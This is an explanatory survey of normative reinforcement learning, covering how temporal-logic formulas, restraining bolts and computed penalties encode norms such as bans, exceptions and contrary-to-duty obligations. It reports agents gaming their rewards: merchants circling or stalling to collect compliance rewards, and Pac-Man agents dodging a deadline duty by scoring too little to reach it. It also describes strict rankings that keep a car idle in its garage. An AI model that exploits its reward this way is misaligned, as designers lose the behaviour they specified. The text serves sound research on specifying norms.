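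Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, modify Q-learning slightly by dropping the discount factor and fixing the value of target states at 1 and of all other terminal states at 0. The learned values then converge to the highest achievable probability of reaching a target. Their proof requires that the agent cannot stay in non-terminal states forever, which holds when episodes have a maximum length and the state includes the step number. For a product with 30,000 states and 10 actions, the method stores 300,000 value estimates and as many visit counts, while a method that learns all the transition probabilities may have to store 9 billion numbers.

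For the trader, the target would be the end of an episode without a breach. The table would then show the highest possible chance of obeying the rule from each state, and nobody would have to choose a penalty. But profit would not affect the policy, so an agent that never trades would be optimal.

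## Why an obligation is not a goal to be satisfied

Negating the formula for the trader's breach gives the agent a condition to satisfy, much like a goal. That is enough for a technical constraint such as "the lift never moves with its doors open", because a lift that violates it is faulty. But a norm describes how an agent ought to behave, and it still applies when the agent violates it.

In logical terms, the difference is that breaking a norm does not create an inconsistency (Governatori 2014, *Thou Shalt is not You Will*). Norms also interact in ways that constraints usually do not. One event can switch a norm on and another can switch it off, as when the trader receives the information and it is later published. An exception can override a norm. In Neufeld's example, a driver may not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. Violating one obligation can also bring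 another into force, which is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. For example, a trader that has traded on inside information might have to report the trade to the compliance department.

### A dispute over a Privacy Act

Governatori doubts that linear temporal logic suits such norms, and argues the point with an invented Privacy Act modelled on Australian law. It has three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
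- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information without permission to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information on the same day. The next day it destroys the personal information without having accessed it. Destroying the personal information excuses the organisation for collecting it, but the organisation never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and they all agreed.

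His LTL version of the Act translates "x is forbidden" as "always ¬x". Logics of obligation usually define permission as the absence of a prohibition, so "x is permitted" becomes "¬ always ¬x", or equivalently "eventually x". Permission to collect information then becomes a prediction that the organisation will collect it. The ban on collecting medical information therefore holds only if the organisation never collects personal information. Collecting personal information illegally lifts that ban, and all the formulas are true of a case that every lawyer considered illegal.

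The translation also causes a problem for rules about what must happen after a breach. The rule "If collecting is forbidden and someone collects anyway, they must destroy the information" gets the condition "(always ¬collect) ∧ collect", which can never be true because "always" includes the present step. Governatori had to add an operator for compensation, which is true if the organisation never collects, or if it collects and destroys the information afterwards.

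Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation and not in LTL. They write formulas for the traces that comply with the Act and for those that violate it:

| Verdict | Formula |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | always (order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Compliance through compensation | eventually (¬order ∧ personal) ∧ always (order ∨ ¬personal ∨ eventually destroy) ∧ always (order ∨ ¬medical) |
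| Violation | eventually (¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬ eventually destroy))) |

Every trace satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The organisation's trace satisfies the formula for a violation, as it should.

Governatori had already conceded that his example defeats only one particular translation, and that someone could derive formulas from a list of the lawful traces. He considers this useless because people must first work out for themselves which traces are lawful. The objection has some force, since the Act's third section refers to permission, while the formulas mention only the court order, currently the only ground for permission. If a new law let hospitals collect personal information, the third section would automatically let them collect medical information too. In the formulas, someone would have to add the exception in both places.

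A program can do some of this work. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) starts from norms written in a logic of obligations and permissions in which exceptions can override rules. For every possible label, a theorem prover derives what is obligatory and checks whether the label fulfils it. The program outputs an LTL formula that excludes every label that breaches an obligation. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the formula is correct if the norms concern single steps and refer only to facts in the labels. The number of labels doubles with every proposition, so 20 propositions require about a million checks, but the program has to run only once, before training.

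### No formula states the obligation itself

A formula that is true when the agent complies is not yet a formula that means "*p* is obligatory when *q*". Neufeld and colleagues argue that LTL has no formula with that meaning. Suppose it had one, O(p, q), and suppose O(p, q) were true of exactly the traces that comply with the obligation. The argument then takes any trace that complies:

1. O(p, q) is true of this trace.
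2. The negation ¬O(p, q) must mean "*p* is not obligatory when *q*", which is a permission to leave *p* undone.
3. Nobody can violate a permission. Someone who may enter a room can also stay outside.
4. The trace therefore complies with the permission too, so ¬O(p, q) is also true of it.

A formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same trace, so O(p, q) cannot exist.

The last step assumes that truth must match compliance for permissions as well as obligations. Requiring the match only for obligations avoids the contradiction. A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion without this assumption. An LTL formula is evaluated on a trace, and a trace records only what happened. A day without trades produces the same labels whether the law forbade trading or the trader saw no opportunity. So no LTL formula can distinguish the two days unless the labels also record which rules are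 in force.

This limitation is less serious for a learning agent than it may seem, because a formula can still identify the breach, and the designer can specify the consequences outside the formula, as a number. The difficulty is choosing which formula to attach the number to.

### Duties that follow a breach

The obvious way to give an agent several norms is to join their conditions with "and" and train it to satisfy the result. This fails for contrary-to-duty obligations. Let *breach* stand for a forbidden trade and *report* for reporting it. The joint condition for the ban and the duty to report is

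(always ¬breach) ∧ always (¬breach ∨ eventually report).

If the first part is true, no breach ever occurs, so the second part is automatically true. The whole formula is then equivalent to "always ¬breach", and the duty to report has no effect. After one forbidden trade, the formula is false whatever the trader does next, so an agent that tries only to satisfy it has no reason to report anything.

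The designer can instead accept any trace on which a report follows every breach. This is called weak compliance, and its formula is the second part alone. The ban then has no effect, because a trader satisfies the formula whether it makes no forbidden trades or reports every one it makes. Neufeld and colleagues prove both results for any such pair of duties that does not interact with other norms.

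Weak compliance is appropriate for some norms. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, calls a contrary-to-duty obligation compensatory if fulfilling it makes up for the breach, as destroying the information does under the Privacy Act. Weak compliance is not appropriate for the norms in the well-known "gentle murder" puzzle, "you ought not to kill" and "if you kill, you ought to kill gently". Killing gently is less bad than killing cruelly, but it does not make up for the killing, so an agent should not be free to kill as often as it likes provided it does so gently. Neufeld calls such cases sub-ideal.

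The 2022 paper uses a simple game to illustrate the problem. A merchant walks through a forest, collecting wood and ore to sell at a market on the far side. Bandits attack the merchant in dangerous areas, where it can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape. The "pacifist" norms require it to stay out of dangerous areas and to hand over its goods if it is in one. On this map, the merchant must cross one dangerous area to get far from home, but it can avoid another one later.

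Neufeld and colleagues worked out by hand the best paths that satisfy each formula. Under full compliance, the merchant never leaves the area around its home. Under weak compliance, it crosses both dangerous areas, although it could have avoided one. With their normative supervisor, which checks each action with a theorem prover as the agent runs, the merchant behaved as intended, handing over its goods in the dangerous area it could not avoid and staying out of the other.

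A single formula cannot produce this behavior because it is either true or false, and there are three outcomes to rank. Compliance is best, a reported breach is worse, and an unreported breach is worst. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that more expressive logics such as LDLf may suit norms better, but an LDLf formula also has only two truth values. The ranking requires separate formulas, each with its own number. If a forbidden trade carries a penalty of 100 and failing to report it adds a penalty of 50, the three outcomes are worth 0, −100 and −150. The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues already has this form.

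### Rewarding compliance pays the agent to delay

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that the original bolt's rewards for satisfying a specification backfire with conditional norms. The condition for obeying "do not take wood from trees" is

always (¬tree ∨ ¬extract),

where *tree* means that the merchant is in a cell with a tree and *extract* that it takes a resource. The formula is true while the merchant obeys the rule at a tree, but it is also true while there is no tree nearby. The bolt therefore pays the merchant on every step without a breach, and a longer run earns more. In the experiments, merchants got stuck walking in cycles to collect this reward.

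A small example shows that the designer cannot always solve this by adjusting the reward. A merchant starts in a dangerous area, with a rock, a tree and the market ahead. It earns 50 for taking a resource and 100 for each resource it delivers to the market. The bolt pays *r* on every step that counts as compliant. Attempts to escape always fail, and after 15 of them the episode ends with a loss of 50. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

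| Policy | Value of the game's rewards | Steps on which the bolt pays *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Obey: fight, take the ore, sell it | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ | 0 to 9 |
| Disobey: take and sell the wood too | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ | 0 to 9, except 4 |
| Stay: keep trying to escape | −50γ¹⁵ | 0 to 14 |

Disobeying gains 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰ from the wood and loses rγ⁴ from the bolt. Obeying is therefore better only if rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰. Dividing by γ⁴ gives

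r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.14 for γ = 0.9.

Staying gains five more payments from the bolt, on steps 10 to 14, but gives up the ore and ends with a loss. Obeying is better only if

50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵ > r (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴).

With γ = 0.9, the left side is about 85.66 and the bracket is about 1.428, so *r* must be below 59.99. But *r* must also be above 103.14, so no value satisfies both conditions. If *r* is 104, for example, obeying is slightly better than disobeying, but obeying is worth only about 753, while staying with the bandits is worth about 816.

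A discount factor of 0.8 would put these two limits at about 76 and 123, leaving room between them. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned the discount factor to the agent's main task.

Their calculation deducts only one payment for a breach. Under the original bolt, a formula that starts with "always" stays false after the first breach, so the disobedient merchant would lose the payments on all six steps from 4 to 9. Any *r* above 22.01 would then deter it. A reward of 40, for example, would do so and still be below 59.99.

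However, the comparison leaves out another option. The merchant can fail to escape once, then fight and carry on lawfully. This adds one reward from the bolt, worth rγ¹⁰, and delays the game's rewards by one step, which reduces their value of 75.37 by a tenth. Delay is therefore better for the merchant than prompt obedience whenever *r* is above 21.62, so even under the original bolt no reward makes the merchant obey promptly. The gap between 21.62 and 22.01 is narrow, and slightly cheaper wood would close it on this map. But if the map also let the merchant waste time after taking the ore, delay would be better at any *r* above 10, because it would postpone only the sale.

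Splitting the bolt's reward into two parts makes the cause clearer. Giving the agent *r* on every compliant step is the same as giving it *r* on every step and subtracting *r* on each step with a breach. Only the subtraction deters breaches. The reward on every step does no harm if all episodes have the same length, since every policy then receives the same amount from it, but it distorts the agent's choices whenever the agent can prolong the episode. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) reports the same tendency to procrastinate in a more recent method that rewards a neural-network agent for complying with an LTL formula.

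### Punishing the breach instead

The normative restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not reward the agent for complying with norms. Its formulas are violation specifications, which become true when the agent breaks a norm, and each carries a negative reward as a sanction. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 proposed defining an act as obligatory if failing to do it necessarily brings a sanction.

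In the wood example, a penalty above 103.14 is now enough, and there is no upper limit. The merchant earns nothing from the bolt by staying with the bandits, so staying is worth −50γ¹⁵, or about −10, compared with 75.37 for obeying.

Negating the condition for compliance gives the violation specification. Neufeld and colleagues do this for three kinds of duty:

| Kind of duty | What it requires | Violation specification |
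|---|---|---|
| Punctual | fulfil the duty on the same step as the trigger | eventually (trigger ∧ ¬duty) |
| Maintenance | keep to the duty from the trigger until the deadline | eventually (trigger ∧ (¬deadline until ¬duty)) |
| Achievement | fulfil the duty at least once between the trigger and the deadline | eventually (trigger ∧ (¬duty until deadline)) |

The inside-information rule is a maintenance obligation. Its trigger is *i*, its duty is ¬t and its deadline is *p*, which gives the formula from the previous section. For an achievement obligation, the formulas imply that fulfilling the duty on the deadline step is too late, and that there is no breach if the episode ends before the deadline. An agent that can end the episode early can therefore escape the duty.

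*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) also defines duties through violations, but within a single logic. Its obligation operator does not allow two obligations with different deadlines to hold at the same time. The bolt avoids this problem because each norm has its own formula and automaton.

The normative bolt labels each step with facts about the agent's state and the action it takes, instead of using its own sensors as the original bolt does. Norms often forbid an action whatever its result, and labels that contain only facts about states may not identify the action. In the 2022 paper, the LTL formula had to describe taking wood from a tree as "a tree here now and wood here on the next step". That description also fits a merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood is already on the ground. With actions in the label, the formula can refer to *extract* directly,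 but the rule-makers now need access to the agent's states and actions.

### Exceptions as refunds

A permission has no violation specification, because nobody can violate it. The normative bolt treats it as an exception to a prohibition and offsets the penalty with an equal reward. In the red light example, one formula would give a penalty of 100 whenever the driver proceeds at a red light, and another would give a reward of 100 whenever the driver safely turns right at one. A safe right turn satisfies both formulas, so the net penalty is zero.

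The designer could get the same result by writing the exception into the prohibition, with the formula "eventually (red ∧ proceed ∧ ¬(right ∧ safe))". A separate refund lets the designer add or remove the exception without changing the original norm, but the refund must exactly equal the penalty. If the refund were 120, every safe right turn at a red light would earn the driver 20, which would encourage the driver to look for red lights.

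### Why the automaton has to reset

All the violation specifications start with "eventually", so after the first breach their automata are stuck in a final state (a sink state), as the trader's was in *violated*. The agent then receives the penalty on every step, so the first breach leads to a very large total penalty and later breaches add nothing to it. A merchant that has to cross one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid the next.

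Sink states cause even more trouble when combined with refunds. Suppose a merchant may take wood only if it has none yet. Its first, lawful piece of wood satisfies both the prohibition and the exception. Without resets, both formulas stay true, and the penalty and the refund cancel out on every later step, so the merchant could take as much wood as it liked with no net penalty.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each breach. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the breach, because the duty is usually still in force. After a forbidden trade during a ban, for example, the trader's automaton goes back to *restricted*. In their 2025 paper, they built these resets into the definition of the product MDP.

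Returning to the previous state gives the wrong result when the breach falls on the same step as the trigger or the deadline. If the trader receives the information and trades on the same step, the automaton returns to *free* after the penalty, and the trader can go on using the secret without further penalty. If the trader trades on the step of publication, the automaton returns to *restricted* even though the information is now public, and the bolt will punish lawful trades until the company next publishes. A better rule is to move the automaton as if the agent had fulfilled the duty on that step. The label {i, t} then leads to *restricted*, as {i} would, and {p, t} leads to *free*, as {p} would.

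### Three merchants

Neufeld and colleagues tested the normative bolt on a version of the merchant game. Without norms, the trained merchant took the route with the most resources and fought the bandits along the way. They then trained it with Q-learning for 5,000 episodes under each of three sets of norms:

| Merchant | Formula | Number attached |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | eventually danger | −5 |
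| Pacifist | eventually (danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload) | −120 |
| Environmentally friendly | eventually (tree ∧ extract) | −100 |
| Environmentally friendly | eventually (tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood) | +100 |
| Early | eventually (home ∧ (¬market until sundown)) | −50 |

The pacifist merchant has the same norms as in the 2022 paper, and *unload* means handing over its goods. Neufeld and colleagues set up the map so that the merchant had to pass through one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods as the contrary-to-duty obligation requires. Later it could choose between a second dangerous area with more resources and a safe route with fewer, and it took the safe route. According to the paper, it would have entered the second area if the automata had not reset. The bolt produced behavior that neither full nor weak compliance, written as a single formula, could produce.

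Staying out of danger is the more important of the pacifist's duties, yet violating it carries by far the smaller penalty. A penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area can be enough because the other norm already lowers the expected reward for entering. Once the bandits attack, the merchant has to hand over its goods or take a penalty of 120.

The environmentally friendly merchant may take wood only if it has none, and it took wood exactly once. The early merchant has an achievement obligation to get from home to the market before sunset. It chose a shorter, less profitable route and arrived in time.

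These results come from a very small world. Escape always fails, so the game involves no chance, and the paper reports one path on one map for each set of norms. Neufeld notes of an earlier version that, because the game is deterministic, a trained merchant has only "one possible game" to play. The three paths show that suitable penalties exist for these norms on this map, but not how often a merchant would break the norms in a world with chance events. The 2026 paper by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler uses a larger test, a Pac-Man maze with neural networks in place of tables.

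The designers also had to find the penalties by trial and error, retraining for each attempt. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) gives this as the reason for developing a later version of the bolt that computes the penalties.

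## Setting the penalties when norms conflict

Trial and error is especially difficult when norms conflict, because the penalty for one norm then affects whether the agent obeys another. Suppose the merchant must reach the market before sunset and avoid dangerous areas, but the only route from home crosses one. If the penalty for entering dangerous areas is too high, the merchant stays near home and misses the deadline. If it is too low, the merchant also enters dangerous areas it could have avoided. In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues introduced the ordered normative restraining bolt to solve this problem. Designers only rank the norms by importance, and an algorithm computes penalties that make the agent respect the ranking.

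### A separate table for every norm

The method belongs to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a list of rewards at each step instead of a single number. Here the list contains the ordinary reward and one entry per norm, which is −1 if the agent has just violated the norm and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a table Q₀ for the ordinary reward and a table Qᵢ for each norm *i*. It then picks the action with the highest value of

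Q₀(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + … + r_N Q_N(s, a),

where *s* includes the automaton states and rᵢ is the penalty for violating norm *i*. In 2022, Neufeld had used a single violation table for a whole set of norms, with a single weight, so that method could not rank one norm above another.

If the norms never conflict, the agent doesn't need a ranking. Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if no other policy does better on any of the norms, from any state. They prove that such a policy exists whenever every state has at least one action that is best for all the norms at once. The merchant's home doesn't have such an action, because staying is best for avoiding danger and leaving is best for reaching the market.

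When norms conflict, the bolt applies them in order of rank. It first selects the policies that do best on the top norm, then, among these, the policies that do best on the next norm, and so on, with the ordinary reward last. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy satisfying this ordering always exists, and that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties satisfies it. In an article for a general audience, Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), two of them add that the guarantee holds so long as the agent learns optimal behavior. It therefore does not cover violations during training or by an agent that has learned imperfectly.

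### Later violations count for less

"Doing best" on a norm means having the lowest expected count of violations, but the count is discounted in the same way as rewards, so the number of violations depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9, two violations twenty steps away count as 2 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.24, so a policy that minimizes the count will commit both to avoid a single violation now. It would even commit eight, which count as 0.97. With γ = 0.99, the same two violations count as 1.64, so the policy would commit the single violation now instead.

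Discounting also gives the agent a reason to postpone violations. Suppose the merchant cannot avoid breaking the top-ranked norm once but can delay the breach from step 10 to step 11. This lowers the discounted count from 0.35 to 0.31. Under a strict ranking, even this small improvement outranks all lower norms, so the merchant would delay the breach even if this meant breaking a lower-ranked norm five times. The problem disappears if the agent can avoid violating a norm altogether, because the lowest count is then zero under any discount factor.

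### Policies that some set of penalties makes optimal

To compute the penalties, the algorithm needs to know which policies an agent might adopt under one set of penalties or another. It uses convex hull value iteration, a method from Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*. They illustrate the idea with guinea pigs that run through a maze and can eat one of four stashes of food:

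| Stash | Hay | Carrot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Each guinea pig weighs hay and carrot differently, with weights that add up to 1. Stash 1 is best for a guinea pig whose weight for hay is above 0.6, stash 2 for one whose weight for carrot is above 0.6, and stash 3 for the rest. No guinea pig should choose stash 4, because on a graph with hay on one axis and carrot on the other, it lies just below the line from stash 1 to stash 3. The other three stashes are corners of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points.

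Ordinary value iteration computes the optimal table for a known MDP by repeatedly updating each entry from the best entries of the possible next states. The convex hull version stores a set of value lists for each state and action, with one number per objective in each list. An update works as follows:

1. For each possible next state, pool the sets of all its actions and discard every list that is not best under any weights.
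2. Combine the remaining sets across the next states, weighted by their probabilities, and multiply by γ.
3. Add the list of rewards for the present step.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that after enough updates, the sets contain the optimal values for all possible weights. The bolt needs only part of each hull, because the penalties must be positive and the weight of the ordinary reward is fixed at 1.

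No choice of penalties will make an agent prefer a compromise like stash 4. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) notes that this limit also applies to methods that automatically adjust a penalty to keep average violations within a budget. The limit does not affect strict rankings, however. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) proved that in any finite MDP some set of positive weights reproduces a given strict ranking, so the policy the ranking selects is always on the hull.

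### From the ranking to the penalties

For a single norm, their proof gives a simple formula. Let π be the policy that the ranking selects. For every policy ρ that violates the norm more often, the penalty must satisfy

r > (reward of ρ − reward of π) / (violations of ρ − violations of π).

The penalty must therefore exceed the agent's gain per additional violation. With several norms, each penalty also changes what the agent gains by violating the others, so the algorithm has to find all the penalties together. It selects a policy from the hull, then solves a linear program that minimizes r₁ + … + r_N while requiring the selected policy to beat every other policy on the hull by at least a small margin ε.

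A simplified version of the merchant's problem, with invented profits and no discounting, shows how this works:

| Policy | Profit | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Enter one area, then take the safe route | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| Enter both areas | 90 | 0 | 2 |

The deadline ranks above the ban on danger, so the ranking selects the safe route. Let *m* be the penalty for missing the deadline and *d* the penalty for each dangerous area entered. The safe route is worth 40 − *d*. It beats entering both areas if 40 − *d* > 90 − 2*d*, so *d* must be above 50. It beats staying near home if 40 − *d* > −*m*, so *m* must be above *d* − 40. The smallest suitable penalties are therefore just above 50 for danger and just above 10 for the deadline.

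The danger norm is less important but needs the larger penalty because obeying it reduces the merchant's profit. Reaching the market is already profitable, so the penalty for missing the deadline only has to make up for what the danger penalty takes away. If a designer set the penalties by importance, say 60 for the deadline and 20 for danger, the merchant would enter both areas.

Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern on their actual map, with penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The trained merchant crossed the first dangerous area, avoided the second despite its extra resources, and reached the market before sunset. With only the ban on dangerous areas, it circled near home until the episode ended. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that ranks pedestrian safety first, passenger comfort second,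 and reaching its destination third. Safety needed a weight of only 0.55 and comfort 0.75, with the destination's weight fixed at 1.

For norms from the earlier merchant experiments, the computed penalties can be compared with those that Neufeld and colleagues had set by hand in 2024:

| Violation | Computed penalty | Penalty set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a dangerous area | 2.9 | 5 |
| Not handing over goods when attacked | 67.7 | 120 |
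| Taking wood from a tree | 88.1 | 100 |

The order of the first two norms does not affect the penalties. The merchant hands over its goods only after it has entered a dangerous area, so it never has to choose between the two duties.

The smallest possible penalties leave little room for error. In the simplified example, a danger penalty of 50.5 is enough when the profit from entering both areas is 90, but if that profit rises to 92, the merchant enters both. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues minimize the weights because they assume that incentives use up the designer's resources. A penalty inside a program uses none, although very large penalties can slow learning. Designers who are unsure of the agent's rewards could choose a larger ε, which gives the selected policy a wider margin.

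### What the computation costs

For the merchant's two conflicting norms, the computation took about 2.5 hours on one core of a server processor and used up to 256 GB of memory. The convex hulls require the most computation. In the worst case, every policy is optimal for some weights, and a world with only 20 states and four actions has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.1 trillion. Each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states.

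Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured how the cost grows on artificial grids with seven cells along each dimension and one objective per dimension:

| Objectives | States | Time for the hulls |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Selecting the policy and solving the linear program together took about a hundredth of a second even in the largest case. Grids with three objectives took at most ten seconds, but the merchant's problem, also with three objectives, took hours. The computers and programs differed, but Barrett and Narayanan also warn that the number of policies on the hull depends on the environment in a complicated way. Designers therefore cannot predict the computing time from the number of norms alone.

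One can also enforce a ranking without computing penalties. Schiehl (2023) trained Pac-Man agents with algorithms that first minimize norm violations and then optimize the other objectives among the policies that remain.

### Suspending and restoring a norm

Separate tables also make it easier to change the norms after training. The agent can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero when adding up the tables, and restore the norm by putting the penalty back. The designer may have to solve the linear program again but does not have to recompute the hulls. To change the ranking, the designer only has to select another policy from the hull and solve the linear program for it. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* that the learned behavior in the car example changes with the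 order of the values.

Neufeld and colleagues tested a change of norms by adding an exception to the ban on taking wood. Only after 15 steps was the merchant permitted to take wood if it carried none. It left the first tree alone, took wood from the second, and obeyed the ban from then on.

This shortcut does not always produce the best policy for the new norms. The tables contain estimates of what will happen if the agent follows its original policy after the present step, and that policy still complies with the suspended norm. Suppose the designer suspends the ban on entering dangerous cells, and a valuable resource lies behind two of them in a row. Under the original policy, the merchant would turn back before the second cell, so the estimate for stepping into the first leaves out the resource, and the merchant stays away. This problem did not appear in the wood test because taking wood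 brings an immediate reward.

Keeping the complete hulls is an exact solution. Barrett and Narayanan note that an agent with all the optimal values can switch to new weights at any time without further learning, but it has to store all those sets. Neither approach lets the agent plan for a future change. A merchant at the first tree cannot take into account that the permission will start a few steps later, because it chooses its action using only the norms in force at that moment.

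### The car that never leaves the garage

Computing the hulls takes too much computation for this method to be used in large environments, but Neufeld and colleagues also object to strict rankings themselves in their 2026 paper. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision that staying in the garage avoids, so a strict ranking keeps the car there permanently, however small the risk and however useful the trip.

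If a trip is worth 10 and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a collision, the formula for a single norm requires a collision penalty greater than 10 divided by 0.000001, or 10 million, to enforce the ranking. The algorithm would compute this penalty correctly, but the car would be useless because it would refuse to make the trip. This problem doesn't arise in the small merchant world because nothing there happens by chance.

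Neufeld and colleagues instead search for penalties that produce a good overall result. They train agents with many combinations of penalties and rate each resulting policy with the formula

ζ = (average score / highest possible score) + Σ b^w(i) × (1 − average violations of norm *i* / highest possible number).

The sum runs over all norms. The number w(i) is the norm's rank, which is higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. The designer chooses *b*, which must be at least 1. According to a 1983 theorem by Sherali and Soyster, a large enough *b* reproduces the strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately use a smaller one, usually 10. The formula doesn't discount violations, so a late violation lowers a policy's rating as much as an early one. The agent still discounts its penalties during training.

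The parameter *b* acts as an exchange rate between norms of different ranks. Suppose one policy commits 5% of the possible violations of a norm with rank 2 and 20% of those of a less important norm with rank 1, while another policy commits 4% and 60%. Compared with the second policy, the first loses b² × 0.01 on the more important norm and gains b × 0.4 on the other. If their scores are equal, the first policy therefore has the higher rating for any *b* below 40. Under a strict ranking, the second policy would be preferred, even though it triples the violations of one norm to improve by one percentage point on the other.

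But the right value of *b* depends on what the norm protects, and a value that gives sensible results in a video game could be disastrous on the road. For the car, with a single norm of rank 1 and *b* = 10, a completed trip raises the formula's first term from 0 to 1, and a collision risk of *p* lowers the second by 10*p*. The formula therefore favors leaving the garage whenever the risk is below 10%. For the car to refuse any risk above one in a million, *b* would have to be a million.

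Tulcan proposes another way to relax strict norms, a value-based version of the ordered bolt. Its norms serve human values, and the agent may violate a norm whenever those values justify it.

### Ranked norms in Pac-Man

The 2026 paper also replaces the tables with neural networks, which can handle far more states. The network receives a description of the game and one extra input for each automaton state, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Five automata with three states each have 243 combined states but add only 15 inputs. The agent receives a single reward that includes all penalties, because standard deep learning software does not support separate objectives.

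Neufeld and colleagues trained the agents with two common algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the same values as a Q-learning table. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of each action, in small steps. They tested the agents on a version of Pac-Man with 55 food pellets, two randomly moving ghosts, and two power pellets that make the ghosts edible for a while. The agent gets 10 points for eating a food pellet, 200 for eating a ghost and 500 for winning. It loses 1 point for each step and 500 for losing the game. The highest possible score is 1,795.

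The norms included a ban on eating ghosts, a permission to eat the blue one, and a duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. That duty conflicts with the ban and outranks it. For each set of norms, the search tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. A program proposed new combinations based on earlier ratings, and each combination required training five agents. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a full search takes about 2,500 core-hours. That is far more than the merchant's hulls required, but the search needs little memory and many processors can share the work. On the merchant's map, the search and the linear program found different penalties but produced the same behavior.

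The results below are averages per game over 20 newly trained agents, each of which played 10,000 games:

| Norms | Algorithm | Deadlines missed | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| No ghosts | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| No ghosts | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Only blue ghosts | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
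| Only blue ghosts | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| A ghost before 100 points | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| A ghost before 100 points | PPO | 0.056 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| No ghosts, but one before 100 points | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| No ghosts, but one before 100 points | PPO | 0.036 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |

(For agents trained without norms, the table shows how often they would have violated the ban and the deadline.)

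The ban on eating ghosts nearly eliminated violations, but the DQN agents' score fell from 1,490 to 869 because they lost the points from ghosts. Agents without norms earned about 742 points per game from ghosts and 748 from everything else. Under the ban, agents earned almost all of their 869 points from everything else and won more often, so they played the rest of the game better.

These agents also violated the ban less often than agents trained with two recent methods that use a planner to correct an agent's policy. Agents using policy fixes ate an average of 0.19 forbidden ghosts per game, and those using OFTEN-DeepRL ate 0.06. Both methods need an abstract model of the game, while the bolt needs only the violation specifications. When eating blue ghosts was permitted, however, the DQN agents ate slightly more forbidden ghosts than the OFTEN-DeepRL agents, 0.053 per game compared with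 0.03. The PPO agents ate fewer forbidden ghosts but made little use of the permission, eating 0.73 blue ghosts per game compared with 1.90 for the DQN agents. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart.

### When the norms pull in opposite directions

With conflicting norms, the best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost before it reaches 100 points. The PPO agents came close, missing the deadline in under 4% of games and winning 82%. They ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and in 1.6% they ate a ghost and still missed the deadline. The average of 1.03 forbidden ghosts does not show these differences between games. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* warns that weighted penalties control violations only on average.

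The DQN agents won only 18% of their games. They rarely ate a ghost, yet missed the deadline in only 41% of games. These averages imply that in at least half of their games they neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. Because the duty lapses if the game ends before the deadline, the agents avoided both penalties in those games by scoring too little to reach it.

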